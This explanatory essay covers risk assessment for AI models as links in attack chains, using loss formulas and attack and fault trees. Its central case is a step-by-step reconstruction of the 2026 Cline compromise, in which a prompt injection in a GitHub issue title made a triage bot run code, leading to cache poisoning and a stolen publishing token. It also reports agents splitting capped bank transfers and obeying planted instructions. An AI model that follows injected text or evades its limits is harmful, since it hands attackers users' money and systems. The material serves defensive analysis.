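# Assessing risk when an AI model is one link in a longer attack chain

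## What it means for an AI model to be one link in an attack

Most attacks on computer systems take several steps and do harm only if every step succeeds. When an AI model carries out one of those steps, a test of the model measures only how often that step succeeds. A risk assessment has to estimate the whole sequence, because the attack's success rate and cost also depend on what the attacker did beforehand and on the tools, permissions, filters and people that come after the model.

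In a hypothetical case, a company runs two assistants on the same language model. One is a website chatbot that can only write text, and the other reads incoming invoices for the accounts department and can send payments. An attacker hides the same sentence in two documents, telling the model to pay $5,000 to a new account. The chatbot reads one document, and the accounts assistant receives the other as an invoice. The model follows the hidden instruction both times. The chatbot replies that it has made the payment, but no money moves. The accounts assistant calls the payment tool, and the company loses $5,000 unless something stops the transfer.

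A prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's data, and David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix this weakness. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running, in a list from the security foundation OWASP. On incident counts alone, it would not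 make OWASP's top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear cases become public. That may be right, but the same gap between ranking and incidents would appear if practitioners overrated the danger.

The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A configured system, a term from *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. The company's two assistants are different configured systems that use the same model. A link is one step that must succeed for an attack to reach its harm, and the attack chain is the ordered set of links from the attacker's first move to that harm. In accounts, the invoice has to reach the inbox, the model has to follow the hidden sentence, the payment tool has to accept the call, and any clerk who reviews new payees has to approve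 this one. A downstream component is anything that acts on the model's output, such as the payment tool, the clerk, a filter, a database or another organisation's service.

Failure and harm are separate events. Here, the model fails when it follows the hidden sentence, and the harm is the lost money. The severity of the harm is the amount lost.

### The loss from one pathway

For one pathway, meaning one route from a stated failure to a stated harm, the expected loss is a product of three factors:

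expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity given both

The calculation applies to one exposure, meaning a single occasion when the pathway could run, such as the arrival of one malicious invoice. Suppose the accounts assistant obeys 20% of such invoices, 10% of the resulting payment requests get past the checks, and each successful theft costs $5,000 on average. The expected loss is 0.20 × 0.10 × $5,000, or $100 per malicious invoice. If 400 arrive in a year, the expected annual loss is $40,000. Expected losses can be added this way even when the losses are not independent. For the chatbot, P(harm given failure) is zero for theft, so the expected loss from theft is zero however often the model obeys.

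The middle factor is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened, and it is easy to estimate from the wrong cases. For example, a clerk may reject nearly all bogus invoices that arrive by post but approve most of those that an AI assistant has summarised as routine. Only the summarised invoices belong in the estimate, because they are the cases that follow a model failure.

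Each factor needs its own evidence. To estimate P(failure), testers need to run the configured system on inputs like those it will meet in use, including attacks. To estimate P(harm given failure), they force a failure, such as a bad payment request, and see whether it goes through. To estimate severity, they need records of consequences, such as how much money was paid out and how much was recovered. Srivastava illustrates the split with an invented refund agent. In 3 of 20 trials, a planted note led the agent to request a refund above its limit. Testers then forced 60 over-limit requests against a separate check on the server, and none went through. Both tests were needed because the first didn't test the server check and the second didn't test how readily the model obeys planted notes.

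The result is an average, so it hides rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million also comes to $100 per exposure, but few companies would treat it like the invoice problem. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate stress scenario wherever the worst outcome is severe, in which the assessor assumes that outcome happens and asks whether the organisation would survive. The multiplication excludes harms without a natural unit, such as damage to reputation. An assessor can instead estimate the probability that such a harm reaches a stated level.

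Srivastava credits the three-part split to an earlier paper, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026). Their main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a faulty software deployment. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a propagation probability of 0.9, and work backwards to a failure probability of about 0.98. They suppose that faster halting and human approval would cut the propagation probability to 0.15, which would reduce the expected loss to about $74 million. If better testing instead cut the failure probability to 0.1, the expected loss would be $45 million.

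These figures do little more than illustrate the arithmetic. The loss is from a single event and is not an expected loss, the 0.9 is Srivastava and Sah's own score for how automated the firm was, and both improved values are assumptions. The example is no evidence that testing beats oversight in general, but it does show that an organisation can spend money in two places. Srivastava and Sah argue that current practice spends too much of it on the model.

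Two of their assumptions matter for attacks on AI systems. The first is that the failure rate stays the same however much authority the system has. *R-BED* drops this assumption and conditions every factor on the configured system. Experiments with agents support this change. The second is that harm requires a failure, which is true of the invoice theft but not in general. A refund agent can apply its owner's policy perfectly and still hurt customers because the policy is bad, and a person can misuse a system that works exactly as designed. Srivastava treats both of these pathways to harm separately from the failure calculation.

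The assessor's definition of failure also has to cover side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, focuses on "harmful success", in which an agent finishes a harmless task but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way. No attacker is involved. If "failure" means only that the agent did not do its job, these cases count as successes and the estimate leaves out their harm.

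### The model as target and the model as tool

In the invoice case, the attacker turns the defender's own model against them. An attacker can also use a model as a tool to write phishing messages, find software flaws or plan an intrusion into a network that may contain no AI. The US standards institute NIST makes a similar distinction in its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, which treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate areas of work, along with a third area, using AI for defence.

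What an assessor has to estimate depends on whether the model is the component under attack or the attacker's tool. The defender of an attacked component owns many of the later links and can test them directly, but when the model is the attacker's tool, most links belong to the attacker or the victim, and the model may be doing just what its user asked. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the risk from an attacker's tool by multiplying how often attackers start a sequence, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, and the harm. It then subtracts the risk from the same attackers without AI to get the uplift. According to the paper, capability tests measure only the source of the risk. A model that can write working attack code adds little if the attackers already had such code or get stuck at some other step.

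The frequency term can change because, as Srivastava points out, the chance of an attempt depends on the system and its controls, since people try what seems likely to work. A single attack can also involve models in both positions, as when a criminal uses one model to write the hidden text that fools another.

### Why a model's score can mislead in both directions

A model's failure rate alone can overstate or understate the danger, which also depends on how many failures later links stop and on the value of what the rest can reach. With no other checks, a model that obeys half of all injections and can spend up to $100 has an expected loss of up to $50 per attack, while one that obeys 1% and can move up to $1 million has an expected loss of up to $10,000. According to David C, an injection can do at most what an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

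A less obvious problem is that a model's failure rate changes with its surroundings. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two open models the same requests and rules twice, once as a chatbot and once with a working transfer tool in a simulated bank. The rules capped a transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around the cap. As a chatbot, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With the tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, the chatbot declined to move $2,000, while the agent sent $1,000 twice. The models are old and small by current standards and nobody was attacking them, so the percentages will not apply to a present-day system under attack. The design is still good because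 only access to the tool changed.

In the same experiment, counting attempts gives a very different result from counting completed violations. On requests that needed some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the simulated bank blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases when the bank allowed them. These figures come from separate runs under different rules, so the gap between them does not measure how well the block worked.

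The software around a model may affect how often attacks succeed, even when the tools are much alike. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 under injection attacks in three agent frameworks, the programs that feed a model its inputs and carry out its actions. Attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in one framework, 45.8% in another and 48.6% in the third. The most dangerous channel also differed, with planted instruction files working best in OpenClaw and planted emails in Nanobot. The benchmark has only 120 test cases, so some of the spread in success rates could be chance, and the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) defines what an agent test evaluates as the combination of model, control layer and environment, and treats safety as a property of all three together.

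The question still matters because newer models often fail, at least where researchers have tested them closely. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6.1-Terra, as controllers of physical equipment. Instructions planted in emails, vendor updates and driver outputs succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases, and no model refused a task or asked for confirmation first.

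The model still matters. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) summarises an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but objects to the blanket claim. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes judgement. The loss formula supports the reply, because P(failure) is one of its factors, and halving it halves the expected loss if the other two stay the same. Where the attacker has a copy of the model, refusal may even be one of the few links its developer controls. But P(failure) alone does not give the expected loss, which also depends on the other two factors.

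### Where the methods come from

The practice of breaking a disaster into steps and multiplying their probabilities came from nuclear engineering. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that in 1972 the engineer Norman Rasmussen proposed to estimate the risk of a reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call the resulting study, published in 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees, which work back from an accident to its causes, and event trees, which work forward from a first fault. The study is also a warning to anyone who copies the method. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history from the US nuclear regulator, the data were thin, yet the summary gave very low accident probabilities with more assurance than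 they deserved, though a later review praised the methodology. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) proposed a way to model threats from deliberate attackers, with the attacker's goal at the root of the tree. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, describes an intrusion as a series of stages. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study that applied it to AI, using more than 12,000 real incidents to find the stages where AI saves attackers the most. Classical methods fit AI imperfectly because they assume that engineers can list in advance the ways a component can fail. Jackson and colleagues note that language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that mask the error.

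### The order of the work

An assessor starts by tracing the chain for one configured system, from the attacker's first move to a named harm. Tracing it before estimating anything matters because the estimate otherwise tends to cover only the links that somebody happens to have tested. The assessor then estimates how likely each link is to succeed, given that the earlier links have succeeded, and combines those estimates into a figure for the whole chain. That figure needs correcting because attackers can try again and change their approach, and because several safeguards can fail for the same reason. Somebody then has to decide which link to strengthen, or whether to run the system at all. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

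## The Cline compromise of February 2026, step by step

On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant. For about eight hours, people who installed it also got a program they had not asked for. The attack probably began three weeks earlier, with a bug report whose title contained instructions for an AI model. Cline and outside researchers have since traced the likely attack chain, in which the model was only one link.

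### From a bug report to a release

Cline develops its software on GitHub, a code-hosting site where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request). On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow, an automated job that runs on GitHub's service, to read and sort new issues. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that the job ran Claude Opus 4.5 through a ready-made component from Anthropic, the model's developer.

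By default, only people with write access to a repository can start this component, but Cline opened it to every GitHub user. The *Security* page of Anthropic's documentation for the component (2025) had already called this setting a significant risk, suitable only for jobs with extremely limited permissions. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also shipped an example workflow with the same setting, but there is no evidence that Cline copied it.

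The job pasted each issue's title into the model's prompt, so a stranger's text appeared alongside Cline's own instructions. Cline had also given the model tools for running commands and editing files. Khan notes that the firm Aikido Security had already publicly described this combination. Khan tested it by opening issues with injected titles in a copy of Cline's repository, and the model ran the planted code every time. Khan does not report the number of attempts, so the test shows that the link could succeed but gives no usable attack success rate.

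The attacker's access was still limited at this point. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the triage job could read the code and edit issues, but not change the code. The only secret it could access directly was Cline's key for using Anthropic's models. However, GitHub lets all the workflows on a repository's main branch share a cache, which stores files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Code running in the triage job could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the original files, then replace them with altered ones.

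A second job published a test version of Cline every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. It loaded files from the shared cache. It also held the tokens (secret keys) for publishing Cline's code editor extension to the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, and its command-line tool to npm. Altered files from the cache would run inside the nightly job and could send the tokens to the attacker.

Cline had protected its production releases better than its nightly ones. The production workflow did not load the cache, and Cline told Khan that it needed a maintainer's approval. But the nightly tokens could also publish production releases, so an attacker who stole one could skip the production workflow and its approval step. The two extension registries issue tokens to a publisher, while an npm token covers a package, and Cline used the same publisher and the same package for both versions.

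Someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. According to Cline's security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30 a.m.

Every link on this route had to succeed, so in fault-tree analysis the links form a minimal cut set, meaning a set of failures that are together just enough to cause the harm.

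| Link | Owner | What would have stopped it | Known weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can start the triage bot | Cline, using an option that Anthropic supplies | Keeping the default, which admits only people with write access | Yes. Anthropic had marked the option as risky |
| The model follows an instruction in an issue title | Anthropic for the model, Cline for the prompt | Keeping strangers' text out of the prompt; the model itself has no complete fix | Yes |
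| The bot can run commands | Cline | Limiting the bot to reading files and a few GitHub functions | Yes. Aikido Security had described the pattern |
| The triage and release jobs share a cache | GitHub | A separate cache for jobs that read strangers' text | Yes, though Khan says developers often misunderstand it |
| The attacker replaces genuine files in the cache | GitHub | Nothing for certain, but the old daily clean-up made it much harder | Partly. The faster clean-up dates from November 2025 |
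| The nightly release job loads the altered files | Cline | Building releases without the cache | Yes |
| Nightly tokens can publish production releases | The registries for the tokens' scope, Cline for sharing a publisher and a package | A separate publisher and package for nightly versions | Yes. It follows from how the registries issue tokens |
| The npm token still works on 17 February | Cline for the clean-up, npm for its token page | Revoking the right token, or switching off publishing by token | Partly. npm advised switching it off, but the clean-up error was new |
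| People install the bad release | Users and npm | A waiting period before installing new versions | Yes |

Cline controlled several of these links and could have broken the chain without a better model. Khan suggested removing the bot's command tool, not loading the cache in release jobs, and publishing nightly versions under another name, all of which are ordinary settings changes. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) suggests why such a chain can go unnoticed. A scanner for prompt injection would not find a poisoned cache, and a guide to securing release jobs would not cover an attack written as an English sentence. Snyk sells security products and is a partner of Cline, but the point holds for the links in the table. The problem was not limited to Cline's set-up, as Microsoft (2026) reported in June that the same Anthropic component could expose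 a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content.

### The disclosure, from 1 January to 17 February

Khan's record of the disclosure covers most of the dates below. The entry for 28 January comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity.

- **1 January:** Khan reports the weakness privately through GitHub and emails Cline's security address.
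- **8 January:** Khan emails a Cline developer and gets no reply.
- **18 January:** Khan messages Cline's chief executive on X and gets no reply.
- **28 January:** An unknown account opens an issue with an injected title on Cline's real repository, then closes it about five minutes later and renames it "user error".
- **31 January to 3 February:** Cline's nightly release jobs fail in a way that Khan associates with a poisoned cache.
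- **7 February:** Khan emails the security address again and receives only a ticket number.
- **9 February:** Khan publishes the findings. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the vulnerable workflows and starts replacing its tokens.
- **10 February:** An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline. Khan passes this on.
- **11 February:** Cline replies that it has revoked every old token and found no unauthorised releases.
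- **17 February:** Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 with the old npm token.

The injected issue appeared 12 days before Khan published, so the publication did not start the attack. Bargury thinks the unknown account copied the method from Khan's test repository, which Khan has confirmed was public at the time. If so, the attacker learned of the weakness from the test of the model itself. Cline had held the private report for 27 days when the injected issue appeared, and once it acted, the first repairs took half an hour. It later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

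### Two facts that no test of the model would have shown

Nobody can overwrite a file in GitHub's cache, and deleting one requires a permission that the triage job lacked. The attacker therefore needed GitHub to delete the files, which it does when a repository goes over its 10 GB cache limit. Until late 2025, GitHub ran this clean-up once every 24 hours. Under that schedule, the attacker's code would probably have had to keep running until the next clean-up, or get back in then.

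GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced that the clean-up would run every hour from November, but Khan and Cline both describe the clean-up as immediate. Khan dates the change to 20 November, the day GitHub (2025) announced paid storage above the limit. Either way, the attack became much easier. Khan reports using the method successfully in several other disclosures and says it takes minutes within a single job. Khan's free tool, Cacheract, has automated the method since December 2025.

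GitHub's September notice described the new schedule as a performance matter and warned of extra churn in the cache, so a team reading it would have had little reason to reopen a security assessment. In October 2025, an assessor could reasonably have argued that a job with so few permissions was unlikely to tamper with a release. By December that argument had failed because of a change in another company's storage policy, which had nothing to do with the model's failure rate.

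After Khan's disclosure, Cline meant to revoke the exposed npm token on 9 February but deleted a different one. Staff then checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because that view did not include the exposed one. The anonymous email of 10 February gave Cline another chance to find the mistake, but Cline audited its past releases and told Khan that the rotation was complete. Testing the exposed token would have shown that npm still accepted it.

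Cline removed its triage bot on 9 February, but the attack still caused harm on 17 February through a credential that had probably leaked while the bot was running. Removing the bot prevented further attacks through it but did not revoke any credentials already stolen.

Henrik Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that Cline had set up trusted publishing, which lets an approved build job publish with short-lived credentials, but had apparently left the older token route open, so the token still worked. Snyk places the switch to trusted publishing after the incident, but Sai Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, writes that all earlier legitimate releases already used it. If Likhith is right, Cline no longer needed the token the attacker used.

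### What is established and what is inferred

Cline has confirmed that the weakness existed, that it deleted the wrong token, and that a third party used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0. The public archive shows that someone opened an issue containing a prompt injection on Cline's repository on 28 January. Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token from Cline. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done with the bot and the cache, then skips to how the token was used.

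The evidence still supports the inference that the attacker took this route. The injected issue, the strange failures in the nightly job and the anonymous claim to hold an npm token came in the order this route would produce, and the npm claim turned out to be credible. Khan called the triage bot the most obvious way in but would not say for certain that the attacker used it. Bargury presents the whole route with high confidence, although Bargury had to reconstruct the theft with an AI investigation tool after the account and its scripts had disappeared. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies its account with "reportedly".

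The attacker's identity and motive are less certain. Bargury believes the account belonged to a bug hunter, partly because it had just probed a test repository that another company had set up for bug hunters. The mild payload would fit that explanation. The evidence that the account's owner also published version 2.3.0 is circumstantial.

For estimating probabilities, the incident is one success in an unknown number of attempts. Bargury's timeline includes further test issues from the same account up to 31 January, so the first attempt may have failed.

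The number of victims is also uncertain. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity monitors npm, reports about 4,000 downloads of the bad version. Downloads can overcount victims, because automated builds and security scanners also fetch packages, and one machine can fetch the same package many times. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of all versions over 30 days, an average of about 4,650 per eight hours, so the 4,000 looks like the package's ordinary traffic. Some of these downloads did lead to installations. Microsoft's threat researchers describe a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations of the added program that day, in a news report carried by Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

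### Why the harm was small

The added program was OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The attacker changed only the package's installation settings and left Cline's own program file identical to the previous release. Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service that an attacker could use to control the machine. Plate found that this release neither installed nor started that service. Plate's finding is the better guide to what happened because it concerns the package itself rather than OpenClaw in general. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected, and the advisory's severity rating is low.

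Bargury objected to that rating and called the breach as severe as they come. The rating fits what the package did, but Bargury's objection is fair given what its publisher could have done. No safeguard made the payload harmless. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, but the release stayed up for the rest of the eight hours. StepSecurity also sells a check that delays installing new versions for two days, which would have protected anyone who used it.

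With the npm token alone, the attacker could have put any code into those roughly 4,000 downloads. Many would have gone to developers' computers and build servers, which often hold passwords, access keys and unpublished source code. The extension tokens could have reached far more machines. Cline had counted more than five million installations of its extension across several editors, and Khan warned that a malicious update would run on every machine set to update automatically. This larger attack was possible only until Cline successfully replaced those tokens after 9 February, and only if the thief had them. The anonymous sender claimed to have the one for OpenVSX. An assessor who based severity on the recorded outcome would count a few thousand unwanted installations, but the stress scenario that Srivastava recommends would start from the five million.

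## Drawing the chain as an attack tree, attack graph or fault tree

The people who traced the Cline attack already knew how it had ended, but an assessor working in advance knows neither the harm nor the route, so the drawing has to show several possible routes. Attack trees, attack graphs and fault trees are the established ways to do this. They differ in how much of the work a computer can do and in what a reader can learn from the result, but each is only as good as the list of links used to build it.

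### Finding the links

The assessor starts with the top event, the harm at the end of the chain. For the accounts assistant that reads invoices, a usable top event is "the company pays money into an account that no supplier owns". "The model obeys an injection" is not a top event, because at that point nobody has lost anything. In *MATRA*, a method for modelling threats to AI agents, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) want assessors to describe each harm by the specific asset, the property under threat (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and the concrete result, such as the theft of customers' personal data from the production database. Schneier advises drawing a separate tree for each goal, though trees can share branches.

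The next step is a data flow diagram, which shows where data enters the system, which programs handle it, which databases store it and where it goes. A trust boundary is any point in the diagram where data from a less trusted source reaches a more trusted part of the system. The accounts assistant has one at the inbox, where strangers' emails arrive, and another at the payment tool, where the model's text triggers a bank transfer.

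The assessor then works back from the top event and lists what could have happened just before it. Money can leave the company because the payment tool accepted a bad request from the model, because a clerk entered a fake payment by hand, or because somebody changed a real supplier's account number in the database and the assistant then paid a genuine invoice. The model has obeyed a planted instruction only in the first case. Working backwards also saves effort because the search skips weaknesses that don't contribute to the harm. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) gives this as a major advantage of software that searches from the attacker's goal.

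In a second pass, the assessor lists every place where an outsider can put text or files, including email bodies, attachments and the supplier's name on an invoice, and traces each input forward until its path ends or reaches something already on the drawing. In Cline's case, a forward pass from the issue title reaches the triage job and then everything that job can write to, including the shared cache. A backward pass from the release job reaches the same cache through the files the job loads.

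For each link, the assessor records its precondition, the action, the owner and the evidence. It is worth adding the effect, as Longstaff and Wing do, because the effect of one link should supply the precondition of a later one. Where the two do not match, a link is missing. For example, running commands in Cline's triage job did not by itself alter the files that the nightly job loaded, because GitHub first had to delete the genuine ones. The record for that link might look like this:

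| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The attacker can run commands in the triage job |
| Action | Fill the cache until GitHub deletes the genuine files, then save altered ones under the same names |
| Effect | The next nightly job loads the altered files |
| Owner | GitHub for the deletion schedule, Cline for letting the two jobs share a cache |
| Evidence | GitHub's published cache limit and schedule; Khan's successful use of the method elsewhere; the date of the last check |

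The date matters because an owner can change its part of the system later, as GitHub did with the deletion schedule.

### Attack trees

An attack tree divides the attacker's goal into smaller steps. The attacker needs only one of the steps under an OR, but all of them under an AND. In Schneier's example, a thief can get into a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it opens easily later. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which requires both listening in and getting the owner to say it aloud. Schneier marks each step as possible or impossible, which leaves two possible routes, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination. An analyst can also label the steps with costs or probabilities.

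Schneier's trees cannot show the order of steps. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) adds an ordered AND, which requires the attacker to complete the steps in a set sequence. Analysts had used it informally long before then, according to *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025). The Cline route needs an ordered AND because altering the cache after the nightly job has run has no effect until the next night. The usual abbreviation, SAND, can cause confusion because in some fault trees it means that events happen at the same time.

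Attack trees suit early design, when there is no running system to scan and the people who know the plan can draw the tree on a whiteboard. But a tree contains only the attacks somebody thought of. Schneier recommends giving it to another person, adding whatever that person thinks of, and repeating this, possibly for months.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows all the paths an attacker could take through a particular system, and software computes it from the system's configuration and a list of possible attack steps. Longstaff and Wing's report reprints 2002 work by Sheyner and colleagues, who used a model checker, a program that searches every state a formal model can reach. Their example had four possible attack steps, an intrusion detection system and two target machines behind a firewall. The graph showed that an intruder could take over one machine undetected and attack the database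 on the other from there, because the detection system watched traffic from outside but not traffic between the two machines.

That first model had 101 reachable states and took about five seconds. With two more machines, four more attack steps, and extra weaknesses and firewall settings, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours. The graph covers every attack that the model allows, but not necessarily every attack possible on the real network.

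*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) applies 24 general rules to facts about a network, such as which machine runs which faulty program and which machines can connect to each other, rather than listing whole network states. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if it runs a program with a remotely exploitable flaw and the attacker can reach that program over the network. Newly discovered flaws are added as facts, so the rules seldom change. The analysis takes seconds for a network of thousands of machines.

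Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared the predictions of the attack graph tool MulVAL with real attacks. They built eight fictitious organisations with 199 monitored machines, fed MulVAL the output of a vulnerability scanner, and let two teams of security specialists attack for two days. The teams compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had rated impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for machines rated possible. Sommestad and Sandström attribute this mainly to the scanner's errors and the way MulVAL interpreted the scanner's reports.

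The machines ran outdated software and scripted users opened every attachment, so the rates will not carry over to an ordinary office. The two-day limit may also partly explain the low rate among "possible" machines. The 29% is harder to explain this way, because a machine rated "impossible" should have survived however careless its users were. An assessor who finds no path in an attack graph should therefore check the input facts before concluding that the system is safe.

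Sommestad and Sandström also point out that MulVAL assumes an attacker never loses a privilege once gained, so a stolen credential keeps working. This was true of Cline's npm token, even though the assumption sounds pessimistic.

### Fault trees, and where attacks fit in them

A fault tree also starts from a harm, but nobody has to intend it. Its lowest entries, called basic events, are usually component failures. AND and OR gates show how they combine. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a drone that crashes into a person. A damaged rotor or a loss of control can cause the crash, and either a miscalculation or lost messages can cause the loss of control.

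An attack-fault tree attaches an attack tree to one of these events. Pekaric and colleagues credit this form to Kumar and Stoelinga. The drone's messages can get lost because the connection is poor or because an attacker floods the receiver with traffic. To flood it, the attacker has to identify the receiving components and generate the traffic. To place any attack in a fault tree, the assessor finds the component failure that the attack would produce and adds the attack beneath it as another cause.

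The same approach works for the accounts assistant. The event "the payment tool receives a request for the wrong account" may result from a planted instruction or from the model misreading a blurred invoice. The assessor places both causes under one OR gate and draws the later checks only once, because they apply to both.

A fault tree's most useful product is its list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the harm. The drone example has four: a damaged rotor, a miscalculation, a poor connection, and the two flooding steps together. The first three are single points of failure because each can cause the harm alone.

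Pekaric and colleagues built SAFT-GT, a toolchain that semi-automatically generates attack-fault trees from a system's data flow, hardware and software, then passes them to a model checker. Experts at a workshop judged it relevant and practical, and it ran fast enough for its intended use. Neither result measures whether the trees are correct or complete. Two design choices also limit its use for AI agents. It includes an attack only if the attack makes the system fail, so data theft that leaves every component working would not appear. It takes likelihoods from a public score of how likely attackers are to exploit a known software flaw, and a model's general tendency to follow planted text is not such a flaw.

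| Diagram | What the assessor needs | What it gives | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | People who know the design | Alternative routes to one goal | Early design, or a small system |
| Attack graph | An accurate configuration, a list of weaknesses and a set of rules | Every path that those inputs allow | A running system too large to trace by hand |
| Fault tree | Knowledge of how components fail | Minimal cut sets, including accidental ones | A harm that can happen with or without an attacker |

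In practice the three types of diagram overlap. MulVAL, an attack graph tool, can also print an attack tree, and an attack tree has cut sets, like a fault tree or any other tree of ANDs and ORs.

### The Cline attack as a tree

The earlier account listed nine links on the probable route. The tree below adds one invented alternative, in which the attacker steals the same token from a maintainer's laptop. There is no evidence that this happened.

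**Top event: people install an unauthorised release of Cline's command-line tool (AND)**

- The attacker gets the nightly npm token (OR)
  - Through the triage bot (AND, with B2, B5 and B6 in that order)
    - B1: a stranger can start the bot
    - B2: the model follows an instruction in an issue title
    - B3: the bot can run commands
    - B4: the triage and release jobs share a cache
    - B5: the attacker replaces genuine files in the cache
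    - B6: the nightly job loads the altered files
  - Through a laptop (AND)
    - L1: a maintainer keeps a copy of the token on a laptop
    - L2: the attacker copies files from that laptop
- C1: the nightly token can publish production releases
- C2: the token still works when the attacker uses it
- C3: people install the release before Cline withdraws it

To derive the minimal cut sets by hand, the assessor writes AND as multiplication and OR as addition, then multiplies out the brackets:

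top event = (B1·B2·B3·B4·B5·B6 + L1·L2) · C1·C2·C3

top event = B1·B2·B3·B4·B5·B6·C1·C2·C3 + L1·L2·C1·C2·C3

Each product is one cut set. In a larger tree, the same event may appear twice in one product, in which case the assessor counts it only once. The assessor also deletes any product that contains every event in a shorter one, because the events in the shorter one are enough to cause the harm. Neither rule applies here, so the tree has two minimal cut sets, one with nine events and one with five. The shorter set is not necessarily more likely, because five difficult steps can be less probable than nine easy ones.

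The model's failure, B2, appears only in the nine-event set, so a model that never followed instructions in an issue title would have closed the route through the bot but left the laptop route open. C1, C2 and C3 appear in both sets, so breaking any one of them stops both routes. If Cline could break none of the three, it would have to break one of the six other links on the bot route and one of the two on the laptop route, which gives twelve possible pairs. Longstaff and Wing call a group of attack steps whose removal stops the attacker a critical set. They prove that finding the smallest critical set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph.

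The result depends on how the assessor draws the tree. If the laptop held a production token instead, the attacker would not need C1 on that route, and C1 would no longer be in both sets. Publishing nightly versions under a separate name would then protect only against the bot route.

C2 also shows why analysing an attack needs some fault-tree thinking. Cline's token still worked because its own staff made mistakes, and a tree containing only the attacker's moves would leave those out. An assessor could expand C2 into an OR with two branches. In one, nobody tries to revoke the token. In the other, staff delete the wrong token and the check fails to catch the error. That gives four minimal cut sets, two for each branch. C1 and C3 are then the only basic events that all four share, but every set still includes a way to cause the intermediate event "the token still works", so testing the old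 token directly guards against all of them.

### Attack graphs and trees for language-model agents

MulVAL's original rules cover faulty programs and network connections, but not an AI agent that follows an attacker's instructions in its input. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications in which several agents pass work to one another. Its new facts record which agent takes the user's input, which tools and model each agent has, which agents exchange data and which ones reach the internet. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues also started a database of model weaknesses, with 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three papers and their own attacks. Under one ATAG rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes user input, runs on a model with a recorded weakness and lacks input filtering. Other rules extend the compromise to the agents that receive its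 output.

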